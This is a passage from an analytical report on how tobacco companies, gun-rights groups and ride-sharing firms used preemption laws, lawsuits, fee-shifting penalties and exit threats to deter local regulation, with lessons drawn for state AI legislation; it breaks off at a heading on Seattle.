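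Before Ames, Iowa, restricted smoking in restaurants, supporters of the ordinance obtained an opinion from the state attorney general's office that state law allowed local smoking bans. The council also compromised, exempting bars and requiring restaurants to be smoke-free only until 8:30 in the evening. The rule took effect in August 2001. Several restaurants sued, and Philip Morris announced that it would pay for their case. The trial judge sided with the city, but the Iowa Supreme Court reversed the decision in May 2003, which also undid a similar ordinance in Iowa City. An attorney general's opinion can make a council more confident, but it does not bind a court. The defence cost Ames little because a single attorney handled it part time.

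These four cases suggest that cost and outside help explain whether a town defended its ordinance better than the strength of its legal position does. Puyallup gave up within weeks, although its position was at least arguable. Marquette and Ames defended ordinances that their states' courts eventually found unlawful. Offers of help were not always enough, though. Princeton, New Jersey, lost at trial in 2000 and did not appeal, even though a local advocacy group expected to win and offered its support.

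### State laws that remove the power to regulate

A town's chances in these cases depended mostly on the wording of state statutes, so the industry also tried to change that wording. From 1985 it pushed state legislatures to pass laws expressly preempting local tobacco rules, because it had more influence there than with local governments. The number of such laws rose sharply in the 1990s. Mowery and colleagues observed that the industry and its allies often introduced these bills soon after a state's first local ordinances appeared.

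The tobacco industry used lawsuits and preemption bills partly as substitutes for each other. According to Nixon and colleagues, as health advocates learned to defeat the bills, the industry turned to persuading judges that older statutes already preempted local rules by implication. A preemption bill, if passed, was more powerful than a lawsuit because it applied to every town in the state at once and left judges little to decide.

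Two studies have tried to measure how much these statutes reduced local lawmaking. Mowery and colleagues found that at the end of 2001, the 18 states with preemption had an average of 34.8 local ordinances restricting smoking, compared with 80.8 in the other states. The difference was not statistically significant because the counts varied so much within each group. California had 706 ordinances and Massachusetts had 471. Without those two, the average for states without preemption falls to about 48.

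The result also depends on how researchers classify California. Mowery and colleagues treated it as a state without preemption, while Chakraborty and colleagues coded it as preempting local workplace rules throughout their study. Moving California into the preemption group would reverse the comparison, to roughly 70 ordinances against 61, although many of California's ordinances may predate its 1994 statewide law.

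Mowery and colleagues also found slightly fewer indoor workers covered by smoke-free policies in preemption states (69.1% against 72.4%), a difference just short of statistical significance. Smokers there were less likely to favour smoke-free rules (35.6% against 44.1%). The data come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether preemption came before these differences. Voters who dislike smoking bans may elect legislators who preempt local ones.

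Chakraborty and colleagues used a better design, following states from 1999 to 2021. They compared years with and without preemption in the 18 states that had preempted local smoke-free workplace laws at some point, controlling for time and for differences between states. In a year with preemption, a state had on average 0.37 fewer counties enacting a local workplace law (p = 0.002), or roughly one fewer county every two and a half to three years. The effect on restaurant and bar laws was similar, at 0.36 fewer counties (p = 0.008). When the researchers used the percentage of counties instead of the number, the effect on workplace laws was not quite significant (p = 0.064).

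In Illinois, the clearest case, two localities passed smoke-free workplace laws while preemption was in force, and 27 did so after the state repealed it. Nevada and Rhode Island, however, had no local laws before or after repeal. Eleven of the 18 states preempted for the whole period, so much of the study's evidence about change over time comes from the other seven. The study does not include states that never preempted. Repeal also tends to happen when public opinion is already moving against smoking, which would produce more local laws in any case. Preemption probably reduces local lawmaking, but these studies cannot establish by how much.

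Even in states that preempted local tobacco rules, some towns regulated smoking in places the state law did not cover, such as parks or bus stops, and others added penalties for selling tobacco to minors.

Legislatures still use the tactic. In late 2022, Ohio lawmakers voted to stop cities from regulating flavoured tobacco, days after Columbus had approved a ban. Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the bill, and vetoed it again when legislators put it in the state budget. They overrode the second veto in early 2024, so Columbus and other cities had to sue the state (WYSU, 2025). The cities won at trial that spring, but the ruling protected only those that had sued, according to Fortune's *Ohio judge tells government to keep its grubby paws off the peoples* (2024). An appeals court also ruled for the cities in July 2025.

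### Flavour bans and the federal Tobacco Control Act

Since 2009 the industry has also argued that local rules are blocked by the Tobacco Control Act, the federal law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco products. The act bars states and cities from setting their own "product standards", among other things, but a savings clause preserves their power to restrict or prohibit sales. When cities began banning the sale of flavoured tobacco, which appeals to teenagers, manufacturers argued that a ban on selling a flavour was really a standard for how to make the product.

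Every court that had considered the federal preemption argument by November 2022 had rejected it, according to *Tobacco Industry Tries, but Fails, to Argue Federal Preemption* (Twinamatsiko, 2022). Most judges reasoned that a sales ban does not tell a manufacturer how to make its product, even if the manufacturer then chooses to make less of it. In R.J. Reynolds's suit against the city of Edina, however, a federal judge in Minnesota agreed with the company that a rule about flavour was a product standard, but upheld the ban because the savings clause covers sales restrictions. In its case against Los Angeles County, Reynolds also argued that cities could not remove menthol cigarettes from the market because Congress had left them there. The appeals court found that Congress had not required them to stay on sale.

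Most later rulings have gone the same way. The table covers the main decided cases, including some in which the challengers relied on state law.

| Government | Law said to preempt the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Federal | Upheld on appeal, 2013 |
| Providence, Rhode Island | Federal | Upheld on appeal, 2013 |
| Chicago | Federal | Upheld by a trial court, 2015 |
| Los Angeles County | Federal | Upheld on appeal, 2022; US Supreme Court declined the case |
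| Edina, Minnesota | Federal | Upheld on appeal, 2023 |
| State in the Seventh Circuit (Illinois, Indiana, Wisconsin) | Federal | Appeals court refused to block it, April 2026 |
| North Carolina | Federal | Divided appeals court refused to block it, July 2026 |
| Philadelphia | State | Blocked on appeal |
| Washington County, Oregon | State | Upheld by the state supreme court, May 2026 |

The two 2026 federal rulings were on preliminary injunctions, so the judges decided only that the challengers were unlikely to win. In the first, the court held that Congress had left states free to regulate or even ban tobacco sales, as the Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) reported. The second, covered in Law360's *Split 4th Circ. Says NC Vape Sale Limits Pass Preemption Test*, concerned e-cigarettes. Massachusetts was still defending its own ban in August 2026, arguing that the smoke shops could not win because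 too many appeals courts had sided with similar states.

Federal preemption arguments have failed consistently, while state preemption arguments have had mixed results. The appeals court that blocked Philadelphia's ban held that Pennsylvania law preempted it. Nixon and colleagues had found similarly mixed results for state preemption arguments two decades earlier. In the federal cases, judges relied heavily on the savings clause, which let them uphold a ban without settling exactly what a product standard is. A federal AI statute with a preemption clause and no savings clause would leave states in a much weaker position than these cities had.

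Local governments that won in court sometimes still faced long delays in enforcing their rules. Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland, banned flavoured tobacco sales in 2022, starting in 2024. Retailers sued, and the county did not enforce the ban while the case continued, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court OK's Washington County's ban on flavored tobacco sales* (2026). An appeals court upheld the ban in 2025. In July 2026 the Oregon Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal, but the county still had no start date, as it told retailers in *Court Denies Review, Flavored Tobacco Sales Ban Stands* (2026). By then the lawsuit had given retailers at least two more years of sales.

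Twinamatsiko suggested that constant lawsuits may discourage places that dislike litigation from regulating, even when the law is clear, but did not count how many rules cities had abandoned. Any such effect was far from complete, since at least 360 localities and five states had restricted flavoured tobacco by October 2022.

Delay may be one reason companies keep bringing cases they lose. *The role of public law-based litigation in tobacco companies' strategies*, a review of high-income countries, found that the industry rarely won such suits and suggested that it may value the threat itself. An internal British American Tobacco document quoted in *The Policy Dystopia Model* supports that reading. In it, the company conceded that its trade-law arguments were sometimes inconclusive but recommended using them "to lobby local governments in our favour".

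### Philip Morris and the countries that waited

Philip Morris used a similar strategy against national governments, but its treaty claims against Uruguay and Australia failed. Uruguay had enlarged its health warnings and limited each brand to a single version, and Australia had required plain packaging. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2023), an advocacy group, listed these as the only two investment-treaty claims against tobacco-control measures. The tribunal in the Australian case called the claim an abuse of rights.

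*Regulatory Chill* (Kelsey 2018) compares Australia's plain packaging law with a nearly identical one in New Zealand. Australia announced its law in April 2010 and had it in force by December 2012, even though Philip Morris had served notice of its claim before the bill reached Parliament. New Zealand announced its plan in March 2011, but its law took effect only in March 2018. A parliamentary committee reported on the New Zealand bill in August 2014, but the bill didn't get its second reading until June 2016, six months after the tribunal dismissed the claim against Australia.

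The timing fits Tienhaara's view that New Zealand was waiting for the result of the Australian claim, but Ireland and the United Kingdom passed plain-packaging laws in 2015 while that claim was still pending. Kelsey described New Zealand's government as lukewarm about the policy from the start, and argued that industry lobbying and an official preference for light regulation reinforced the legal worry. According to a University of Otago summary of their research, Crosbie and Thomson found that by 2014 New Zealand officials were already describing the bill as consistent with the country's trade obligations. The delay therefore outlasted official doubts about the law's validity, and a reluctant government may have found the lawsuit a convenient reason to hold back.

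Canada's retreat from plain packaging in the 1990s is just as hard to interpret. Tobacco companies threatened a claim under the North American trade agreement, and many observers believe the threat deterred the government. But according to IISD, a 1995 Canadian Supreme Court ruling against the country's main tobacco law finally ended the debate.

*After Philipp Morris II the regulatory chill argument failed yet again* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2016) took the Uruguay award as evidence against the whole idea of regulatory chill, since Australia and Uruguay both kept their laws and Uruguay would probably recover its legal costs. That answers the charge that tribunals strike at health laws, but it doesn't address the claim that needs testing, which is that other countries held back from regulating in the years before the awards.

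*International investment liberalization, transnational corporations and NCD prevention policy non-decisions* (Milsom, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 89 sources on treaties and health policy and found very few empirical analyses. The most relevant one for tobacco is *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (Moehlecke, 2020). According to PoliSciData's summary, *Investment Disputes Hit Anti-Smoking Rules*, Moehlecke found that the disputes significantly delayed two anti-smoking regulations in other countries, both rich and poor, but had no effect on related anti-smoking policies that nobody had formally challenged.

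This is stronger evidence than the New Zealand case because it compares challenged rules with unchallenged ones. If governments had lost interest in tobacco control, both kinds of rule should have spread more slowly. But Philip Morris chose to challenge new and strict packaging rules, which might have spread slowly anyway, and the industry was lobbying against the same rules at the same time. The result also rests on two disputes brought by a single company. It is reasonable evidence that a pending case can delay adoption of the challenged rule elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about how long such delays last or whether they would occur in another industry.

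## Firearms: state laws that let gun groups sue cities

Gun groups already had state laws overriding local rules, which the tobacco industry spent the 1990s lobbying for. Pennsylvania has barred its towns from regulating the lawful ownership, possession, transfer or transport of guns since 1974, and Florida has barred local gun rules stricter than its own since 1987. Towns in both states kept or passed gun ordinances anyway. A preemption statute stops a town only when someone persuades a court to apply it, and hardly anyone in Pennsylvania could do that.

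The obstacle was standing, the rule that a plaintiff must have a personal stake in a dispute before a court will hear it. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania held in 2009 and 2010 that gun owners could challenge an ordinance only after breaking it or facing prosecution under it, according to its 2026 decision in *Firearm Owners Against Crime v. City of Harrisburg*. A typical ordinance banned guns in parks or required owners to report lost and stolen guns to the police. If a city never prosecuted anyone, its ordinance was almost impossible to challenge in court.

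In 2009 the gun control group CeaseFirePA wrote to the Erie council that eight Pennsylvania cities had passed rules requiring owners to report lost or stolen guns, and that only two had been sued. The Pennsylvania House Republican Caucus' *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2020) quotes the letter as evidence that cities were deliberately breaking state law.

Mother Jones' *This Scrap Metal Law Is Being Used to Disarm Pennsylvania’s Gun Laws* reported that even under the old rules, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group in Washington state, had used the threat of an expensive preemption suit to get some small towns around the country to repeal their gun rules.

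### What each added penalty does

Gun groups asked state legislatures to add consequences for breaking the ban on local gun laws. *Major NRA Defeat* (2015), a statement from the gun control organisation Everytown, called Pennsylvania's version "punitive preemption". The term means preemption that also exposes local governments or officials to fines, damages, fee awards or removal from office.

Florida legislators acted first, adding penalties to the state's preemption statute in 2011 after many lawsuits against local governments, according to *Florida Supreme Court Upholds Penalty Provision in State Preemption Statute* (2023) by NRA-ILA, the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm. Florida Bulldog (2023) describes most of those penalties. Pennsylvania added its own in Act 192 of 2014, which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Leach v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2016) describes.

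| Added provision | State | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Membership groups can sue on behalf of any member who owns guns | Both | A suit becomes more likely, and in Pennsylvania the town loses its best defence, that nobody suffered harm |
| A losing town pays the challenger's lawyers | Both | Losing costs more |
| The town pays even if it repeals the rule during the suit | Pennsylvania | Backing down after a complaint arrives is no longer cheap |
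| Compensation for the challenger | Pennsylvania (lost income); Florida (damages up to $100,000) | Losing costs more |
| A fine of up to $5,000 for a knowing and wilful violation | Florida | The official pays, not the town |
| No public money for the official's own defence | Florida | The official needs a lawyer and has to find the money |
| Removal from office by the governor | Florida | The official's job is at stake |

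Pennsylvania's rule on repeal closed off a strategy that some towns relied on. In the worked example earlier, the hypothetical town did best by passing its ordinance and repealing it if a complaint arrived, a plan worth about $20,000. If the town must also pay the challenger's legal bill up to the repeal, the plan loses money once that bill exceeds roughly $22,000. Sal Panto, the mayor of Easton, described a similar plan in 2008, when he said the city would not defend a proposed gun ordinance if anyone challenged it, according to WHYY's *Pa. cities vary in response to firearm ordinance rulings, legislative activity*. Act 192 was harsher than federal fee-shifting has been since *Lackey*, because the federal rule now spares governments that repeal in time.

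The expected-value formula does not capture the effect of Florida's personal penalties, which fall on the official rather than the town. Suppose the ordinance in the example is worth $200,000 to a town of 10,000 people, or $20 a person. A council member who lives there gains about $20, plus any credit for the vote, but risks a $5,000 fine and a private lawyer's bill. A council member in a large city faces the same risk, because the city's budget can't be used to pay these costs.

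The "knowing and wilful" condition should protect officials who make an honest mistake about state law. It probably also makes a warning letter more effective, because an official who has read one will struggle to claim ignorance of the law.

### Act 192 and the 93 towns

Act 192 began as a two-page bill on scrap metal theft. Legislators added the gun provisions in October 2014, and Governor Tom Corbett signed it on 6 November. The act gave standing to anyone in Pennsylvania who could legally own a gun, and to any organisation with such a person as a member.

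Some councils acted within two weeks, before the act took effect in January. West Mifflin, a borough near Pittsburgh, had passed a rule on reporting lost or stolen guns by 6–1 in December 2009. Its council voted 6–0 on 18 November 2014 to have a repeal drafted, according to Firearm Owners Against Crime's *West Mifflin on Tuesday took a step toward repeal* (2014). Norristown, outside Philadelphia, repealed its own reporting rule the same day, according to its municipal code (2016).

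Joshua Prince, a lawyer for several gun groups, then warned nearly 100 municipalities that they would face legal action unless they rescinded their gun rules. About a week after the act took effect, Prince said at least 22 of them had repealed theirs or planned to, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Novel law prompts Pa. towns to rescind gun measures*. *FICG Files Letter with Borough of Doylestown* (Prince, 2014) disapprovingly quotes Doylestown's council president as complaining that "we're basically being forced to repeal these laws at gun point".

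The best count, from June 2015, found at least 93 municipalities that had repealed or amended their gun rules, according to WHYY's *Pa. gun law prompted nearly 100 municipalities to alter ordinances*. Reporters telephoned municipalities and searched databases of local codes. Lower figures of around 20 also circulate, but they look like early tallies, or counts of cities that leave out boroughs and townships.

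Gun groups sued only five governments: Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, Harrisburg, Lancaster and Lower Merion Township. For each government they sued, roughly 19 others changed their rules without a suit.

Officials openly cited the cost of being sued. The solicitor for West Homestead, a borough of 2,000 people, told WHYY that towns like it "really can't afford to be sued". Mother Jones reported that Clarion's manager thought the lost-or-stolen rule Clarion had just repealed was common sense, but that a lawsuit would be financially unsustainable. Reading's officials said the same about a legal battle, although one councilman added that a local gun law would not solve the problem. In Reading, the threat may have ended a rule that had already lost some of its support.

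The towns that held out were mostly large, as the formula predicts, and three of them (Philadelphia, Pittsburgh and Lancaster) had sued to overturn Act 192. State legislatures considering AI bills are more like Philadelphia than West Homestead because they have an attorney general's office and a large budget, so they probably won't back down as readily as the 93 towns that did so within six months.

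### How close this comes to an experiment

Act 192 comes closer to a natural experiment than anything in the tobacco record. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes one factor and leaves the rest alone, so that its effect shows up clearly. The act changed who could sue over local gun rules and who paid, but it made no previously lawful rule unlawful. The courts then removed it for a reason unrelated to guns. The Commonwealth Court struck it down on 25 June 2015 because Pennsylvania's constitution limits a bill to one subject, and this one covered both scrap metal and suits against cities. The state Supreme Court agreed in June 2016.

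The speed of the response is the strongest evidence that the act caused it. West Mifflin turned against its rule in twelve days, after keeping it for five years.

However, the act covered all of Pennsylvania at once, so there were no unaffected towns in the state to compare with, and nobody seems to have matched its towns with similar ones in another state. The act also made towns more likely to lose, because their main defence had been that challengers lacked standing. The 93 repeals therefore reflect a higher risk of a suit, a higher risk of defeat and a bigger bill, and the count doesn't show which mattered most. Prince's letters may also have had a separate effect by informing part-time councils of state law they had been unaware of.

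Many of the repealed rules were also easy to give up. Yardley's had been on the books for decades, the borough's solicitor said in WHYY's *Fearing lawsuit, Yardley Borough holsters gun law*, and Allentown had seldom enforced its own. A council would probably fight harder for a new AI law with an active sponsor than for a rule that nobody uses.

There is also no reliable count of how many Pennsylvania municipalities had gun laws, so the 93 can't be turned into a reliable share. CeaseFirePA's director, Shira Goodman, thought there were nearly 100, which would mean that almost all of them backed down. But that was an advocate's round number, and the real share could be much lower.

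### Few of the rules came back

Most of the repealed ordinances did not return once the act was gone, which suggests that the act alone had not held towns back. WHYY found in 2016 that most municipalities were not revisiting the question, and that Erie considered such rules unenforceable whatever the legislature did.

A few towns did pass gun rules again. Norristown adopted a new 72-hour reporting rule on 4 October 2016, less than four months after *Leach*. The House Republican Caucus listed Jenkintown, Whitemarsh, Cheltenham and Haverford as also passing similar ordinances between 2016 and 2019. Jenkintown's mayor said in 2015 that the council was "very disappointed" to repeal its rule and would try to restore it, according to WHYY's *Next move in Pa. gun debate*. Even if all five towns were among the 93, that is about one in twenty.

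The low number is hard to interpret because the threat of lawsuits had not really gone away. Within days of *Leach*, a state senator was advancing a bill to reinstate the same provisions, including legal fees when a town repealed its ordinance during a suit. Governor Tom Wolf promised a veto, but Goodman expected towns to wait and see. The Observer-Reporter's *Despite ruling, Pa. towns might go slow on gun laws* reported that Prince promised legal action against Allentown and Easton if they went ahead.

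Allentown's city council unanimously repealed its lost-or-stolen gun rule in 2015 to avoid a lawsuit. The repeal lasted, and cost was not the only reason. When the mayor tried to bring the rule back in August 2016, council members voted 2–1 to shelve it indefinitely. *Allentown Tables Lost and Stolen Gun* (2016), a post on the local blog Lehigh Valley Ramblings, reported that an assistant city solicitor and the district attorney had both advised rejecting it. By then the debate was about whether the rule was lawful, which apparently had not worried the council when it first passed the rule.

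There is good evidence that Act 192 led to repeals, but much weaker evidence that it is the reason they lasted. The repeals could have lasted anyway, because a council needs a majority and some effort to pass a rule again.

After the act was struck down, most of the gun groups' challenges to local governments failed at first because the plaintiffs again lacked standing, according to WHYY's *Lower Merion will fight firearms ordinance ruling*. Lower Merion was the exception. One of the plaintiffs lived there, and an appeals court ruled against its ban on using guns in parks. The NRA's Lancaster case cost well over $100,000, according to the group's lawyer, and produced no ruling.

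Harrisburg's case has lasted much longer. Firearm Owners Against Crime and several gun owners sued on 16 January 2015. A trial judge dismissed the complaint in 2018, the Commonwealth Court revived most of it in 2019, and in 2021 the state Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that gun owners may challenge an ordinance before the city enforces it against them. In September 2024 the trial court permanently barred Harrisburg from enforcing four ordinances, including one from 1821 on firing guns. In January 2026 the Commonwealth Court sent the challenge to a fifth back for more argument. The 2021 ruling gave gun owners much of the access to court that the legislature had tried to give them in 2014, though without the awards of legal fees.

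### Cities with free lawyers

The CeaseFirePA letter to Erie also said that the Brady Center, a national gun control organisation, had promised to represent for free any Pennsylvania municipality sued over a lost-or-stolen rule it had passed. Lancaster's council heard the same offer and passed its rule unanimously in June 2009. In the earlier worked example, free counsel was enough to tip the decision towards adopting.

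The House Republican Caucus objected that the same thing had happened in Pennsylvania. Its brief argued that local politicians "saw no downside" once they no longer had to spend taxpayers' money on a defence, and it attributed the five new ordinances after *Leach* to this loss of financial risk. The brief was written for one side and is not neutral evidence, but supporters and opponents of these rules agreed that legal bills deter councils.

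Donated counsel did not fully relieve Pittsburgh of the burden of litigation. The Brady Center defended the city's ordinance on reporting lost or stolen guns, as The Northside Chronicle's *Brady Center to represent city in gun ordinance defense* (2009) reported, and the NRA's suit failed on standing. But in 2016 city officials were still reluctant to enforce the ordinance, because another case would take up more of the city lawyers' time.

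Ten years later Pittsburgh went much further. After a gunman killed 11 worshippers at a synagogue, the city banned assault rifles and high-capacity magazines and set up a procedure for taking guns from people whom a judge found to be an extreme risk. Gun owners and gun rights groups sued the city, the mayor and six council members by name. The city never enforced these laws, and the Commonwealth Court struck them down. WESA's *Pittsburgh efforts to regulate firearms likely dead after state Supreme Court ruling* (2024) reported that officials had hoped a case brought by Philadelphia would restore local power, but the state's highest court unanimously rejected that case in November 2024. Money for lawyers lets a city test its legal position in court, but the courts rejected Pittsburgh's.

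### Florida's penalties after Parkland

The gun rights group Florida Carry (2022) told the Florida Supreme Court that more than 200 jurisdictions had amended or repealed gun ordinances, including some of the cities then before the court. It argued that without the 2011 penalties, local governments would go back to ignoring the statute because suing them would cost too much. Florida Carry was defending the penalties, so it had a strong reason to show that they worked, but its count is consistent with Pennsylvania's 93.

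The challenge to the penalties grew out of the February 2018 shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland. The plaintiffs were 33 cities and counties, more than 70 elected officials and Nikki Fried, then the state's agriculture commissioner. They did not challenge the 1987 ban that the penalties enforce. Most of the local governments were in South Florida, but Orlando, Tallahassee and St. Petersburg also joined.

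That choice helps show what the penalties deterred. A council that passed a plainly forbidden rule would have lost in court before 2011 as well. After the 2011 law, council members could no longer pass a rule near the edge of the ban, or a largely symbolic one, and let a judge decide without risking their own money. Few governments would sue over a penalty for passing gun rules unless some of them wanted to pass one. But a plaintiff in such a case has to present itself as deterred, so the lawsuit alone cannot show how many ordinances Florida's cities would have adopted.

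In January 2023 the Florida Supreme Court upheld the penalties 5–1, according to WFIT's *Florida Supreme Court rejects challenge to gun law* (2023). The cities had relied partly on legislative immunity, which protects lawmakers from lawsuits over their votes. The justices held that local governments have "no lawful discretion or authority" to pass ordinances that violate state preemption, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Upholds Law That Bans Gun Restrictions* (2023). On that reasoning, legislative immunity does not cover votes for such ordinances.

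A lower court struck down one of the penalties, which let the governor remove officials from office, and that part of its ruling stayed in place after the appeal, according to Giffords' *Preemption of Local Laws in Florida*.

These provisions could be applied to subjects other than guns. A state that barred its cities from regulating AI could add the same fines, and city council members considering a chatbot ordinance would then risk being fined personally, as local officials in Florida do. State legislators who vote for an AI law pay nothing personally if a challenge to it succeeds, though their state may have to pay the challenger's legal fees.

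### Illinois's ten-day window

Illinois used a deadline rather than a penalty to limit local assault-weapon rules in July 2013. A court had ordered the state to allow people to carry concealed guns, and during negotiations over the new law the gun lobby wanted to stop towns from regulating firearms at all. Legislators compromised by giving towns ten days to pass their own assault-weapon rules, NBC Chicago reported. After 19 July, towns would permanently lose that power.

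The window is useful because it forced councils to choose. Postponing a rule meant giving it up, and towns held public meetings about it.

Fewer than 20 of about 1,300 municipalities acted, by NBC Chicago's count. Only those with home-rule powers were eligible, so the rate among eligible municipalities was higher than the 1.5% these figures imply. NRA-ILA (2013) counted about 60 local meetings and only seven new bans. The totals differ partly because some towns passed rules short of a ban. Winnetka, for example, regulated how owners store and transport assault weapons, while Highland Park banned them.

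Legal costs do not seem to have been the main reason that towns declined. *Lake Forest takes a pass on banning assault weapons* (Miller, 2013) reports that the council left the matter to the state, even though hundreds of people had come to a meeting to urge it to take a stand. Others who favoured doing nothing told NPR Illinois (2013) that gun rules belong at the state or federal level. NRA-ILA credited the gun owners who turned up to object. These explanations do not rule out fear of a lawsuit, which towns could easily present as deference to the state.

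Chicago appeared to have litigation in mind. Its proposed ban excluded any firearm to the extent that other law preempted the city from regulating it. NRA-ILA's *Illinois* (2013) linked that wording to earlier losses of more than $2 million.

Most Illinois councils passed nothing, even though the state had expressly allowed these rules and a challenger would have had to rely mainly on the Second Amendment. Many local governments do not want to regulate guns, regardless of legal advice, and some of Pennsylvania's 93 were probably among them.

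Deerfield, Illinois, preserved its option to ban assault weapons by passing only a storage rule in 2013, which it turned into a ban in 2018. Opponents argued that the ban was a new law and came five years too late. An appeals court treated it as an amendment and sided with the village. In November 2021 the Illinois Supreme Court deadlocked, which left that decision standing, according to Capitol Fax's *Deerfield wins assault weapons ban case after deadlock* (2021).

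### The gun groups' case

Gun groups deny bullying towns. They say the legislature decided in 1974 that Pennsylvania should have one set of gun laws, scores of towns ignored that decision for 40 years, and Act 192 gave somebody the means to make them comply. Kim Stolfer, the founder of Firearm Owners Against Crime, said that before the act, officials were going to "thumb their nose at a system" that would not hold them responsible.

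Gun groups also argue that an ordinance can do harm without a single prosecution. Jonathan Goldstein, a lawyer for the NRA, told WHYY that law-abiding owners change their behaviour to comply with rules that have no legal force. This is also a chilling effect, caused by the government. A city could pass a rule that state law forbids, never enforce it, and then tell a judge that nobody had suffered any harm. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in 2021. It said gun owners in Harrisburg had to obey the ordinances and give up what they saw as their rights, risk prosecution, or stay out of the city.

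The House Republican Caucus estimated that such ordinances affected more than 930,000 gun owners in 19 municipalities. That figure is likely too high because the caucus applied the statewide rate of gun ownership to places that include Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, where ownership is probably lower.

The courts have mostly agreed with the gun groups about the law. Besides the Harrisburg and Pittsburgh rulings, the Commonwealth Court struck down Philadelphia's lost-or-stolen rule. WHYY's *Court rules against Philadelphia lost gun reporting law* reports that one of the judges who voted to strike it down lamented that the result would put lives at risk. Many of the 93 towns therefore probably gave up rules they would have lost anyway. The gun groups' constitutional argument has been tested less in these cases. The Harrisburg plaintiffs relied on both the right to bear arms and preemption, but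 the 2024 injunction rested on preemption alone.

The case for punitive preemption is weakest where the law was uncertain. In 2009 the Pittsburgh councilman Bruce Kraus argued that the state ban covers only lawfully possessed guns, and so not stolen ones. This was a reasonable reading of the statute, and the courts took years to reject it. Pittsburgh could afford to test it because the Brady Center paid for its lawyers and a standing rule blocked the NRA's challenge. Under Act 192, a borough of 2,000 people making the same argument would have risked having to pay its opponents' legal fees if it lost.

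## Ride-sharing: lawsuits, exit threats and state preemption

Gun groups spent decades winning state laws that override local gun rules. Uber and Lyft won similar laws for ride-sharing in most states within about three years. American cities had regulated taxis since the 1930s, so the two companies usually had to deal with city governments first.

Collier, Dubal and Carter (2017), in *Labor Platforms and Gig Work*, found that Uber fought hardest against rules giving drivers the rights of employees and rules limiting the supply of drivers. Nearly half of Uber's drivers leave within a year, so the company constantly needs new ones, and a fingerprint check or a cap on vehicles slows recruitment. The disputes in Austin, Seattle and New York City were all about driver supply, driver pay or both.

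### What the companies did, step by step

The companies often started carrying passengers before the authorities approved. Pennsylvania's state regulator sought $11.3 million from Uber for more than 120,000 violations, then settled in 2017 for $3.5 million, or about $29 a violation. Philadelphia's parking authority ticketed drivers and impounded their cars. Uber promised to pay, and ten months later it had more than 12,000 drivers in the city, still without permission. These figures come from *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery et al., 2018), a critical report from two workers' advocacy groups, the National Employment Law Project and the Partnership for Working Families.

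Uber had little need to sue at this stage. A preliminary injunction would have let it carry on as before, but it was already doing that by ignoring the rule and paying the fines.

Next, the companies got their passengers to lobby. In January 2016 the commissioners of Miami-Dade County, Florida, were about to choose between two ordinances, one much closer to what Uber wanted. In a campaign that involved no legal argument, Uber emailed every rider in the area a one-click link for writing to their commissioner. It copied the messages to the commission's chairman, who then withdrew the stricter proposal he had backed.

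The companies also threatened to leave. They suspended service in Broward County, next to Miami-Dade, until the county passed the ordinance they wanted. In Texas, one or both companies pulled out of Austin, Corpus Christi, Galveston, Houston and Midland.

Unlike a threat to sue, a threat to leave lowers V, the value of the law itself in the expected-value formula, because residents who get the rule lose the service. Free lawyers and a sound legal position don't help a council counter it. But the threat can be a bluff. Lyft left Houston in November 2014 over fingerprint checks, while Uber threatened to follow, won some concessions and stayed.

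Any lawsuits against cities came after all this. Borkholder and colleagues sorted the companies' tactics into four groups, which they called barging in, buying influence, bullying officials and bamboozling customers. Lawsuits are not among the four, and the main examples of bullying are threats to leave.

The last step was a state law that took away cities' power to regulate ride-sharing. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model bills, began circulating one on ride-sharing in 2014, and parts of it appeared in many state laws. NetChoice, the association that now writes to governors about AI bills, had Lyft as a member and gave ALEC presentations on ride-sharing legislation. Uber also drafted bills. In Florida, the sponsoring senator's staff sent Uber the first version under the name "our Uber language". By 2016 the company had 370 lobbyists in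 44 states.

### Austin: a lost referendum and a new state law

Uber and Lyft launched in Austin without permission in the first half of 2014, and the city passed temporary rules that autumn. While council member Ann Kitchen's committee worked on permanent rules, Uber added a "Kitchen" option to its app that offered riders a horse and buggy. The council still adopted rules similar to those for taxis, including fingerprint-based criminal checks on drivers.

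The companies responded with a petition for a looser ordinance. It drew more than 25,000 certified signatures, which forced the council to adopt the companies' version or put it to a vote, according to the legal news site JD Supra. On 7 May 2016 Austin's voters rejected it by an official count of 49,208 to 39,109 (Travis County, *May 7, 2016 Joint General and Special Elections*, 2016). The companies had spent $8.6 million, or about $220 for each vote they won, and had outspent their opponents by 80 to 1 (Fortune, 2016). Both stopped service two days after the vote.

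The Texas legislature overruled the city the following spring. The House passed HB 100 by 110–35 on 20 April 2017 and the Senate by 21–9 on 17 May, according to the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the regulation of transportation network companies*. The act reserves the regulation of ride-sharing to the state, with exceptions for places such as airports, and voids every local ordinance on the subject. It does not include the fines or threats of removal that make preemption punitive. It requires background checks but not fingerprints, and it makes drivers independent contractors rather than employees if they can choose their own hours and work for rival apps. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 29 May, and Uber and Lyft returned to Austin the same day, the Texas Tribune reported.

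The companies spent less on lobbying Texas legislators in the first half of 2017 than on their failed campaign to persuade voters. Borkholder and colleagues put the lobbying spending at between $1.2 million and $2.3 million, not counting the companies' lobbying there in earlier years.

It is hard to say how much Uber and Lyft's exit from Austin contributed to state preemption. Several start-ups that accepted fingerprinting replaced them, and Mayor Steve Adler said the city should be proud of how it had coped. But the Greater Austin Chamber of Commerce's *Uber and Lyft back in Austin* (2017) described a year of complaints from companies and conference visitors. The exit also gave the governor an argument for ending local rules. In the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Signs Bill Ending Local Regulations Of Transportation Network Companies* (2017), Abbott said a patchwork of rules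 was "forcing businesses out of the Lone Star State".

Neither company appears to have sued Austin over the fingerprint rule. A court would have had to find the rule unlawful to strike it down, but the state legislature could override it with enough votes.

### Seattle: four years in court

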